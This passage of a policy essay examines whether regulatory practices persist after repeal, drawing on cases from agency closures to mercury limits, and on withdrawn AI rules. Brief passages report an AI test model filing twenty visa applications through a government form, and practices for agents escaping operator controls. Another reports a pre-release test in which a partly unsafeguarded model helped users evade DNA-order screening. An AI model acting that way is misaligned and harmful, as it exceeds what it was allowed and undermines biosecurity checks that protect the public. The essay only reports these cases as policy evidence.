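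These are hypotheses, and the essay calls for case studies to test them. The headcounts show how staff grew under a rule, but not how many would have stayed without it. The essay predicts mild persistence that fades as real enforcement declines, because staff then run out of recent penalties to cite. It also concedes that a bank would usually profit from dismissing these staff.

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the network of interests around the old policy and create a new one. He added in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that durable policies lead companies or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse, and weaken the institutions from which opponents operate. The Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, survived years of attempts to repeal it. Governors, hospitals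 and insurers defended its expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Congress did repeal a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to control costs, which lacked similar defenders, although economists involved in the law's design thought such measures mattered most for holding down spending.

Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, urge policy analysts to consider whether a law will build its own support or undermine it. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that trouble is likely when many people each gain a little and a few groups each lose a lot. By this reasoning, AI safety rules are politically fragile, because safer AI benefits almost everyone slightly while a handful of developers bear most of the cost. Auditors and compliance staff are an exception, a small group that gains a lot from the rule. But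 they depend on the developers for fees and salaries, so defending the rule in public could mean campaigning against their clients and employers.

Repeal is also a reform, and it can reshape interests in the same way. Airline deregulation in the United States lasted partly because it abolished the agency that had defended the old system, according to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008), a review of Patashnik's book. Closing an AI agency and dispersing its staff is therefore harder to reverse than suspending the duty and leaving the agency in place.

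### How often agencies die

The best-known evidence for the common claim that government agencies never die is *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976), which compared American federal agencies in 1923 and 1973. Only 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. But *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) points out that Kaufman admitted his data favoured survivors. The sample consisted largely of bodies that performed core functions of the state, and it missed any agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973.

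*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) corrected this by following 426 federal agencies from their creation between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, the government had terminated 251 of them. Lewis reports this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure given in *Bureaucratic Deaths* in The Wilson Quarterly.

In this count, an agency can be terminated while its work continues. Lewis includes agencies whose name, location and functions all changed, even though their staff and some functions survived. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry on the remaining work. But the Bureau of Mines, which Congress closed the same year, lost most of its functions, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. Programmes seem to last longer than the agencies that run them. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that about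 15% of federal programmes die within twenty years.

In Lewis's cases, agencies' functions often moved elsewhere because the law still required somebody to perform them. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, quote Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary making this point to Congress in 1996, when Republicans wanted to abolish the Department of Energy. O'Leary said most of the department's programmes would continue because they were lasting responsibilities of government. Repeal removes the legal requirement, so an agency's functions are less likely to move elsewhere than these cases suggest.

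Agencies created by statute tend to last much longer than those created by executive action. Lewis found that statutory agencies were about half as likely to be terminated. Boin and colleagues studied 63 organisations from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term, 16 of which still existed in 2007. Those created by law lasted 36.9 years on average, and those created by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5. Only eight were created by order, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

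Politics also affects whether agencies survive. In Lewis's data, an agency's risk of termination rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation. The pattern is similar in Britain, where *The politics of agency death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) found that politics mattered more than performance for the survival of executive agencies. Friendly governments close agencies too. Democratic presidents and Congresses abolished 83% of the New Deal bodies that disappeared. *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) examined 723 British public bodies that operated at arm's length from ministers, and found that those that governments had set up to make their regulatory commitments believable were less likely to close.

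Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of being closed peaks about five years after it starts. They explain this with a model in which politicians need time to learn whether an agency is failing or defying them, and hesitate to close it because closure is costly and almost impossible to undo. Severance pay, transfers and concessions to an agency's supporters can make closing it cost more in the short run than keeping it, and the government closed fewer agencies when deficits were high. If AI agencies follow the same pattern, those that governments founded in 2023 and 2024 will face their greatest risk around 2028 and 2029.

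### When the form survives without the substance

An agency can survive and do very little. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, note that opponents of a law can underfund its programmes or pass new policies that leave it without effect. Patashnik calls the second tactic "smothering", and Kelman describes it as leaving a reform on the books while destroying its spirit. For example, the Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks to make the system simpler and more neutral, but George H. W. Bush, who was vice president when it passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president.

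Budget cuts can also drive out people the agency never meant to lose. The experts with the best outside offers can leave first, and in AI those offers come from the companies the agency oversees. The agency then keeps its powers but has fewer people who know how to use them.

Studies of agency survival mostly miss decline in agencies that stay open. Lewis accepts that the death rate would be higher if it included agencies whose missions had changed so much that they had become different bodies. The US AI Safety Institute received a new name and mission in 2025 but stayed in the Commerce Department, so it still counts as surviving by Lewis's definition.

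Staff sometimes resist. *In-House Regulators* cites research on the Environmental Protection Agency, whose monitoring and enforcement increased early in Ronald Reagan's presidency despite a smaller budget and a hostile White House. But staff can resist only if they stay, and the essay also cites evidence that civil servants were leaving in Donald Trump's first term.

The equivalent inside companies is symbolic compliance, meaning policies and paperwork that satisfy a rule without changing practice. It is common wherever regulators can check documents more easily than conduct, and it is likely to outlast a repeal because paperwork takes little effort to maintain.

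Suppose that 80 of 100 companies published an AI risk policy under a rule, and 40 tested their systems thoroughly. Without the rule, 20 would have published a policy and 10 would have tested. After repeal, 70 still have the policy and 13 still test. By the measure used for the Brazilian electricity programme, 83% of the rule's effect on policies persists, but only 10% of its effect on testing does. Someone who surveyed only policies would conclude that the rule's effect had largely lasted.

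The fullest account of this work in AI companies is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of the people who do it. "Responsible AI" here covers fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. The review found that practitioners had become more aware of these concerns, that the work had become more professional and routine, and that companies increasingly used toolkits, guidelines and documentation. But practitioners often still lacked training and support from their organisations, and the tools often did not fit their products. Symbolic compliance is plausible under these conditions, though a team with too little support may instead be trying hard and failing.

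Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators put real accountability ahead of procedural compliance and use the expectation of regulation to encourage companies to build capacity. Their evidence is limited because most of the studies they reviewed relied on interviews, only nine included participants from Asia, and the review stopped collecting papers in August 2025, so it covers little of the period in which governments were withdrawing AI rules.

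If companies do this work because they expect rules, a change in expectations could undo it without any repeal. A company that hired a responsible AI team because it expected a law could dismiss the team once it stopped expecting one.

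## What happened after earlier repeals outside AI

AI rules are too young to show what remains ten years after a repeal, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Few of those cases are clear tests of repeal, because in several the authorities ended only part of a requirement, or threatened to end it and then changed their minds.

### The mercury standard for American power plants

In 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which limit the mercury, acid gases and toxic metals that coal- and oil-fired power plants release. Plants had to comply by April 2015, though many received an extra year. On 29 June 2015, the Supreme Court ruled in *Michigan v. EPA* that the agency should have considered costs before deciding to regulate. The Court sent the matter back for a new justification, but the standards stayed in force in the meantime.

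By then the industry was in the middle of a large round of investment. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Coal plants installed mercury controls to meet compliance deadlines* (2017), owners fitted pollution controls to about 87 gigawatts of coal plants between January 2015 and April 2016, and closed nearly another 20 gigawatts.

In 2018 the Trump administration prepared to revisit the justification for the mercury standards. Utilities that had opposed the standards asked it to leave them in place, according to E&E News' *In about-face, utilities urge EPA to keep mercury rule*. The Edison Electric Institute (2018), the main trade association of investor-owned utilities, wrote to the EPA with other power associations and two unions. They estimated that plant owners had spent more than $18 billion to comply.

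The signatories also had reasons that concerned the future. In 2018, some state commissions, which decide what many utilities may charge, were still reviewing whether companies could add the cost of the controls to customers' bills. Utilities would have found it harder to argue for this if the law no longer required the equipment. State governments were also counting on the controls in their air quality plans. The signatories did, however, ask the EPA to consider less frequent performance tests for plants that ran less often.

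The plants kept using their controls, but this is weak evidence that controls stay in use after a requirement ends, because the law never stopped requiring them. The rule did create a group of companies with an interest in its survival.

The fall in emissions also had several causes. The EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts mercury emissions from coal plants in 2021 at 90% below their level before the standards. But the agency's *Progress Report* shows that coal plants generated about a third less electricity in 2017 than in 2010. Owners had retired 259 units and converted 74 to other fuels. Lower generation alone would have cut emissions by about a third. In 2018, utilities reported a fall of nearly 90%, which implies that emissions per unit of electricity fell by roughly 85%, so most of the improvement came from cleaner operation.

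The EPA did withdraw part of the regime in February 2026, when it rescinded amendments from 2024 and restored the 2012 version. The amendments had tightened the limit on fine particles, required continuous monitors, and ended a looser mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal (Hart-Curran 2026, *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*). Opponents of the repeal pointed to the EPA's own finding that 93% of the industry already met the tighter particle limit. The agency agreed that most plants were doing better than the law required, but did not think this justified the cost of the limit.

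The particle limit and its repeal may both have made little difference at those plants. The EPA nevertheless projects that mercury emissions will be 23% higher in 2030 and 2035 than under the 2024 rule. Nobody can check this projection yet, partly because President Trump had exempted most plants from the 2024 rule until July 2029. The environmental lawyer John Walke warned in The Allegheny Front's *Trump administration rolls back mercury rules for coal-fired power plants* that operators could now run their pollution controls less often to save money, with no continuous monitors to detect it.

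### Investment before a rule reaches the courts

Power companies plan their plants years ahead, so they may start complying with a rule while it is still only a proposal. In *Policymaking by Proposal* (2017), the law professor James Coleman argues that by the time a court can strike down a rule, companies may have already made the investments the agency wanted. He argues that agencies know this and propose more than they expect to keep, and that their proposals are often especially aggressive when the legal basis is weakest.

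*In-House Regulators* notes that Coleman's argument concerns industries in which regulators set prices, such as power generation. Companies in these industries can often recover approved spending from their customers, so they lose less if a court later rejects the rule. Companies that sell at market prices bear that risk themselves and have more reason to wait before complying.

Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2022), in *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, studied generators of this second type. They estimated how likely owners thought federal enforcement was by comparing generators under the federal standards with generators under state mercury rules, which owners regarded as nearly certain to take effect. The perceived probability was 100% in 2012, 43% in 2014 and 99.9% in 2015. Two and three years before their deadlines, generators under the federal standards had installed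 controls at substantially lower rates than generators under state rules. The estimate depends on the assumption that owners saw the state rules as certain, and some of those rules were weaker than the federal standards.

In 2008 a federal court ruled against the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which limited sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions in the eastern states. Companies still installed most of the equipment they had planned for it, according to the EIA. Between 2008 and 2011, coal plants with a combined capacity of 69 gigawatts added sulphur controls, and plants with a combined capacity of 23 gigawatts added the most effective nitrogen oxide controls. However, some owners needed the equipment to meet state rules or settle lawsuits, and the interstate rule itself stayed in effect until the end of 2014.

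### Smaller companies and the outside audit

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires public companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that keep financial reports accurate. Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to examine the controls and give an opinion, called an attestation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed the attestation requirement for the smallest companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. Most had therefore never bought an attestation, so their conduct shows what companies choose when no law has ever required one.

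Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimate in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. They also estimate that companies lost $719 million in operating performance because they left weak controls unrepaired, and that failure to disclose weak controls delayed a $935 million fall in market value. The $935 million reflects investors learning of the problems late, so adding it to the lost performance would overstate the damage.

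An exempt company could still buy the audit, but investors could not always tell whether it had. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) recommended that the SEC consider making companies disclose this. The report also found that exempt companies had corrected their published accounts more often than companies that had to comply. Smaller companies tend to have weaker controls anyway, so the gap does not measure the effect of the exemption.

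In April 2012, Congress also let most newly listed companies skip the attestation and some other requirements for up to five years, and applied the change retroactively to companies that had listed since 8 December 2011. Li and Tang (2019), in *"À la Carte" versus "Prix Fixe" Regulation*, compared these companies with others that had listed earlier in 2011 and just missed the exemption. In the three days around enactment, the exempt companies' shares returned 3% more, worth about $26 million for an average company. Expected savings in audit fees were only $1.14 million over five years. Investors evidently welcomed the package as a whole, which also loosened rules on accounting and on disclosure of executive pay.

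Smaller companies were then more likely to drop the attestation, since its cost is a heavier burden for them. Companies with two classes of shares, which give insiders extra votes, were more likely to keep meeting all the requirements. Li and Tang explain that investors with weak voting rights especially need close monitoring of managers. In the earlier model's terms, these companies benefited more from the system that survived withdrawal.

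In 2020, the SEC exempted most companies with annual revenue below $100 million from the internal control audit (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*). This came closer to a repeal, because many of those companies had been buying the audit under the old rule. GAO later examined 100 corrections of company accounts from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 73% reported ineffective controls and serious weaknesses in them, compared with 59% of the 44 others. GAO warned that this sample does not represent companies in general.

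### Conflict minerals after 2017

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told the SEC to make companies report whether their products contain tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold that may have financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours. Under the SEC's rule, a company first makes a reasonable inquiry into where the minerals came from. If they may have come from the region, it must investigate its supply chain and publish a report. After a court struck down part of the rule for violating free speech, SEC staff announced in April 2017 that they would not recommend action against companies that made only the initial inquiry.

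GAO's annual reviews of the rule show no sudden drop in filings. About 1,320 companies filed in 2014, about 1,230 in 2016 and about 1,080 in 2019. The number fell by about 45 a year before the announcement and about 50 a year after it. Most companies that had investigated their supply chains also continued to describe those investigations.

Like the mercury standard, this rule was still partly in force. Companies still had to file, and the staff's announcement did not bind the commission, which could have resumed enforcement. Large customers, especially in electronics, kept asking suppliers for the information, and a similar European Union law took effect for importers in 2021. Companies had also built a common questionnaire and a shared programme for auditing smelters, which spread the cost of continuing among hundreds of members.

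Continued reporting also shows little about mines or armed groups. Even when the SEC enforced the whole rule, most companies that investigated could not determine whether their minerals had financed fighting. Those companies could keep reporting at low cost partly because the rule allowed them to say they could not determine this.

### Britain and the CE mark

Manufacturers put the CE mark on products such as toys, machinery and electrical goods to declare that they meet European Union (EU) rules. An independent body must first check riskier products. After leaving the EU, Britain introduced its own mark, UKCA, in January 2021 and planned to stop accepting CE a year later. British requirements were still almost identical to the EU's, so many products needed new labels and a second approval from a British body, but no changes to the products themselves.

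The government moved the deadline to the start of 2023 and then to the end of 2024. In August 2023 it announced it would accept CE marking indefinitely for most of the products involved, and legislation followed in 2024. UKCA remains an option. Medical devices and construction products have separate arrangements.

Britain could legally stop accepting the CE mark, but manufacturers that also sold in the larger EU market would still have needed it, so UKCA would have added a cost without replacing one. In this case, the companies that lost money were those that had paid early for UKCA approvals they turned out not to need. Inflation and a shortage of British testing capacity also gave ministers reasons to back down. The case shows how existing infrastructure can defeat a change in the law, but because the ban on CE never took effect, it does not show how companies would have behaved under it.

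### Equipment that owners stopped using

In each of these cases, something besides past spending gave companies a reason to continue. Where that reason disappeared, people stopped using equipment they already owned.

Nitrogen oxide controls at coal plants are closely comparable to the mercury controls. The most effective type mixes ammonia with the exhaust gas and passes it over a catalyst, which can remove more than 90% of the nitrogen oxides. Under the trading programmes that covered the eastern states, a plant needed a permit for each ton it emitted in the summer smog season. It could buy permits from other plants or sell spare ones.

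McNevin (2015), in *Recent increases in nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from coal-fired electric generating units*, followed coal-fired plants from 1999 to 2014. The number with catalysts rose from 6 in 1998 to 250 in 2014. But buying permits became much cheaper than running the catalysts. The price of permits for one ton fell from $6,650 in January 2009 to less than $100 by August 2011, while a ton of ammonia, which removes about a ton of nitrogen oxides, cost around $470. Among the 200 largest emitters, average emission rates at plants with catalysts doubled during the programme. McNevin calculated that plants released more than 290,000 tons of avoidable pollution over five summers.

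McNevin gives detailed figures for five representative units. These are enough to calculate the share of each unit's improvement that remained in 2014, if its emission rate before the catalyst was installed is a fair estimate of its rate without the programme.

| Unit | Rate before the catalyst | Best rate with it | Rate in 2014 | Share of the improvement left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9943 | 0.337 | 0.047 | 0.150 | 64% |
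| 39442 | 0.478 | 0.066 | 0.372 | 26% |
| 31223 | 0.397 | 0.087 | 0.370 | 9% |
| 60042 | 0.355 | 0.039 | 0.367 | none |
| 31492 | 0.381 | 0.047 | 0.411 | none |

*Rates are in pounds of nitrogen oxides per million British thermal units of fuel energy.*

A glut of permits removed the incentive without any repeal or change in the law. McNevin also cites cheap natural gas and falling demand for electricity, which reduced the plants' income, and a rise in the price of ammonia. Total summer emissions still fell, because gas plants were replacing coal.

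Motorcycle helmet laws show how people respond when a legislature repeals a duty. In the late 1960s the federal government began to withhold some highway money from states without helmet laws, and by 1975 nearly all had one. Congress removed the penalty in 1976, and by about 1980 more than twenty states had repealed or narrowed their laws. Better measurements exist for a later wave of repeals. In 1997 Arkansas and Texas stopped requiring most riders aged 21 and over to wear a helmet. Before the change, roadside observers for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found about 97% of riders wearing one in both states. By May 1998 the share was 52% in Arkansas and 66% in Texas.

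Most of these riders already owned a helmet, so wearing it cost nothing extra, but they still had to put up with its heat and weight, or their dislike of it, on every ride. In states without a general helmet law, roughly half of riders wore one. If the same share would have worn one in Arkansas and Texas without a law, about 4% of the law's effect remained in Arkansas within a year and about a third in Texas. The Texas figure may include a lag that later disappeared. Repeal can also attract new riders who dislike helmets, so not all of the fall in helmet use comes from riders changing their habits.

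Louisiana repealed its helmet law for most adults in 1999 and restored it in 2004. Helmet use fell sharply after the repeal and rose sharply after the law returned.

### What separates the persistent cases

During Trump's first term, MIT Sloan Management Review asked 22 strategy scholars whether companies would voluntarily stay close to the original standards after environmental regulations were rolled back. Fourteen disagreed (four of them strongly), five were neutral and three agreed. These answers are forecasts, not evidence of what companies did, but several scholars gave reasons that fit the cases. Joshua Gans thought little might change where companies had paid fixed costs, but that their incentives to comply in daily operations would weaken. Tom Lyon expected large multinationals such as carmakers to stay close to the old standards because they had sunk investments, expected the rules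 to return and had to consider foreign rules. Lori Rosenkopf argued that self-regulation works better when offered as a substitute for existing rules than after a rollback, when companies can easily defect.

Someone still required or rewarded each practice that persisted. The mercury standard and the duty to file on conflict minerals remained law, the EU still required the CE mark, and some investors still wanted audits. The amount already spent on a practice is a poor guide to whether it will last. Owners stopped using both expensive catalysts and cheap helmets when using them brought more trouble than benefit.

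This agrees with the model of compliance systems, in which the cost of restarting creates the band where the outcome depends on history. A rider can put a helmet back on in seconds, and an operator can turn the ammonia back on without buying another catalyst. They lose almost nothing by stopping, so the band nearly disappears even if the equipment was expensive. Operators might also have stopped using mercury controls if the standards had lapsed. By the EIA's count, about 78 of the 87 gigawatts that added controls used a system that injects powdered carbon into the exhaust. It was the cheapest type to install, at about $11 per kilowatt, but operators have to keep buying carbon.

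Brazil's electricity rationing is the best evidence that a policy's effects can last after the requirement ends. Half the saving lasted at least twelve years, and households had no financial reason to go back because using less electricity kept lowering their bills. The closure of coal plants while the mercury standard was in force also had a lasting effect. Utilities told the EPA in 2018 that those plants could not be reinstated, and repealing the standard would not have brought them back. The effects of export controls may be more like those plant closures than like helmet use if foreign rivals build factories before the controls are lifted.

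## AI rules that were revoked, replaced or postponed since 2025

AI rules are much newer than mercury limits or helmet laws, and governments withdrew some of them before companies had to comply. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. Colorado repealed its first AI law before it applied, and the European Union (EU) postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems six days before the first were due to start. The legal texts show what ended in each case and what replaced it, but much less is known about what companies did next.

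### The reporting duty in the 2023 order

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of very large AI models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report those as well. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry.

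In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had begun to use this power. In September the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it. When Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, no regulation remained to require the reports, so the duty to report ended. The department has not published what it received or when companies stopped reporting, so we can only infer that they did stop.

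Companies kept testing their models, but only partly because of the order. Seven leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to test models before release, and Anthropic published its own safety policy that September. These companies would probably have done much of their testing without the order, so any lasting effect it had on testing is hard to detect.

The threshold of 10^26 operations has outlasted the duty attached to it, since legislators can easily reuse a number. California adopted it in its 2025 law on frontier AI (the most advanced models). A Utah bill that failed in 2026 also used it, as does the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

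Federal officials began to demand reports again in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed incidents that involved government systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). One of its test models had submitted twenty visa applications through a public State Department form (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The White House's Super Intelligence Force (named with Trump's preferred term for AI) declared that companies had to report and fix such incidents as a national security obligation, but its statement mentioned no penalty. New events prompted this demand, and it covers incidents, whereas Biden's order covered training plans and test results. It is therefore poor evidence that the old duty had a lasting effect, although a company that still had its 2024 reporting staff would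 have found it easier to meet.

### Chief AI officers, inventories and the NIST framework

The order also governed how federal agencies used AI. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, and in March 2024 the White House budget office set out the details in memorandum M-24-10. Revoking the order did not cancel the memorandum. Three days later, Trump signed another order requiring officials to review everything done under Biden's order and the budget office to revise M-24-10 within sixty days.

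The budget office issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025. It kept the chief AI officers, the agency governance boards and the annual public inventories of AI uses. It merged M-24-10's two risk categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting", into one, "high-impact" AI. Agencies must still test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal. They were given a year to comply. The budget office dropped the separate duty to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination, and the option for people to refuse an AI decision and have a human decide instead.

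The parts that continued had support outside Biden's order. Trump had required inventories in a 2020 order, and Congress wrote that requirement into law in 2022. A 2020 statute also requires the budget office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The post of chief AI officer had no such history, but the new administration wanted agencies to adopt AI faster and could use the officers for that. Their survival shows that a post created for oversight can last by taking on a new purpose, as State Street's voting team did. It does not show hysteresis in the strict sense, because a memorandum in force still requires agencies to have the officers.

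The risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, did not depend on Biden's order. Congress commissioned it in 2020, and NIST published it in January 2023 as voluntary guidance on finding and managing AI risks. The order did lead to a companion document on generative AI, which NIST issued in July 2024. In July 2025 the White House recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

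The companion document gained a new legal role after the order that commissioned it was revoked. Texas enacted an AI law in June 2025 that can give companies a defence against penalties if they follow the document. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna still cited the document in a letter to the commerce secretary in August 2026 (Khanna, 2026).

### The office that tests models

Biden's executive order on AI did not mention the US AI Safety Institute, although the institute is often counted among the order's creations. The Commerce Department announced the institute two days after Biden signed the order, and placed it in NIST under that agency's existing powers. It tested models under voluntary agreements, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. Trump's revocation of the order therefore had no direct legal effect on the institute. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center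 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it towards national security risks and the assessment of foreign models.

For about a year CAISI carried on much of the institute's technical work. According to OpenAI, in July 2025 CAISI staff had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which acts on a user's behalf, and looked for security flaws in it. NIST's website lists an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and an agreement to help the government test models before buying them.

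CAISI's position then weakened quickly. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns's successor resigned in July. Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let publication resume, as his office announced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Khanna's letter made the same complaint in August.

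Meanwhile Trump gave the central role in testing to another agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The framework is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing. The order requires only that NIST be consulted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors.

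The White House completed this framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Even so, officials were influencing releases. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration approved, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Schiff asked the administration what process and standards it used to limit access to models. Biden's order had required companies to report but gave officials no power to hold back a release. Developers' written duties are lighter than in 2024, but the government's informal influence has grown.

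By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and had no permanent head. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The House draft bill of June 2026 would have given the center ten times that $10 million. Two former officials told AP that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

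The centre still produces work. In October it helped the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent escapes its operator's controls. Developers may share reports of such incidents with the centre, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. That month the data company Scale AI also published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. It was the first test from Scale's partnership with the institute, which was announced in February 2025, a month after the revocation, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported. The centre has not published its own assessments of named American and Chinese models.

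Indirect evidence suggests that some developers still submit models to CAISI. Khanna's letter quotes an account of a recent model's behaviour in tests by the British institute and CAISI, so at least one developer was still cooperating in 2026. The October practices draw on the centre's experience of running secure tests on frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But public documents don't show which companies submit models now, or how often, because the web page was deleted, publication halted and the framework remains unpublished.

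Outside testing also continues through other bodies. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a private evaluator of biological risks, access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. SecureBio found that an early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused to help users evade the checks meant to stop dangerous orders of genetic material. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The test therefore led to a change in the model, which is better evidence that outside testing works in practice than a published policy would be.

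This kind of access depends on the developer's consent. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. On 1 December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers tests of OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI had evidently not cut off the institute's access, but the newest of those models had been on sale for two weeks, so the tests do not show that the institute had access before release.

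On 29 September Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord that calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check each company's controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new legal requirements. The accord may give evaluators more clients, but a company can choose its evaluator and end the contract.

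### Colorado's law that never applied

Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, focused more on ordinary companies than on frontier developers. It covered AI systems that play a large part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats protected groups. Companies that used them also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and tell people when AI was involved in a decision about them.

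The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the risk programme, the duty of care and the impact assessments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center told Broadband Breakfast that the change removes "many important safety and testing requirements". In the terms of the earlier model, the legislature removed the duties with the highest running costs and kept the disclosure and record-keeping duties.

There appears to be no published survey of what companies did with the compliance systems they had prepared. Most of the available material is advice to clients from law firms, which sell compliance work. It describes what companies should do, so it can't show whether a lender in Denver, for example, kept its risk programme. Finding out would require comparing companies that had prepared with similar ones that had not, from 2024 onwards.

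Some of the work companies did to prepare for Colorado's AI rules still has a legal use. Since 2023, Colorado's privacy law has required companies to assess automated profiling that could treat consumers unfairly, although it does not cover employees or job applicants. California adopted privacy regulations in 2025 that require risk assessments for AI used in important decisions, including employment. A national employer that had prepared for Colorado's rules can reuse much of that work in California, while a company that operates only in Colorado has less reason to continue it.

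Repeal also removed the legal presumption that a company had taken reasonable care if it carried out the steps the first law required. Without that presumption, an assessment that finds bias may mainly help a plaintiff, so a cautious lawyer might advise a client to write less down. This is speculation about how lawyers will respond, but repeal could leave companies with less documentation than they would have kept had the law never existed.

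The repeated delays may also have a lasting effect, because companies that prepared early paid for duties that never applied, as happened to manufacturers that bought British UKCA approvals, while companies that waited saved money. A sensible company might now wait until the last moment to prepare for the replacement.

### The EU's postponement

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, introduces its duties in stages. The strictest duties for ordinary products apply to high-risk systems. These are either used in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing, or built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Makers must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and technical documents, allow human oversight and show that a system conforms to the law before selling it.

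The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the first group's duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and the second group's from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Those duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that break them.

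Late standards were a main cause of the postponement. In 2023 the Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the technical standards for high-risk systems. These matter to companies preparing to comply because a company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the law. The two bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. That October they shortened their procedure so that some drafts could skip a final vote, and aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

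The Omnibus gives the committees more time to finish the standards before companies need them. If the duties had begun in August 2026, companies would have had to build systems without the standards and then rebuild them to match. The committees are still writing standards for legal duties with a set start date, unlike committees whose rules have been repealed. However, employers may withdraw the experts they lend to the committees because the deadline is no longer close. No public count of committee members shows whether this has happened.

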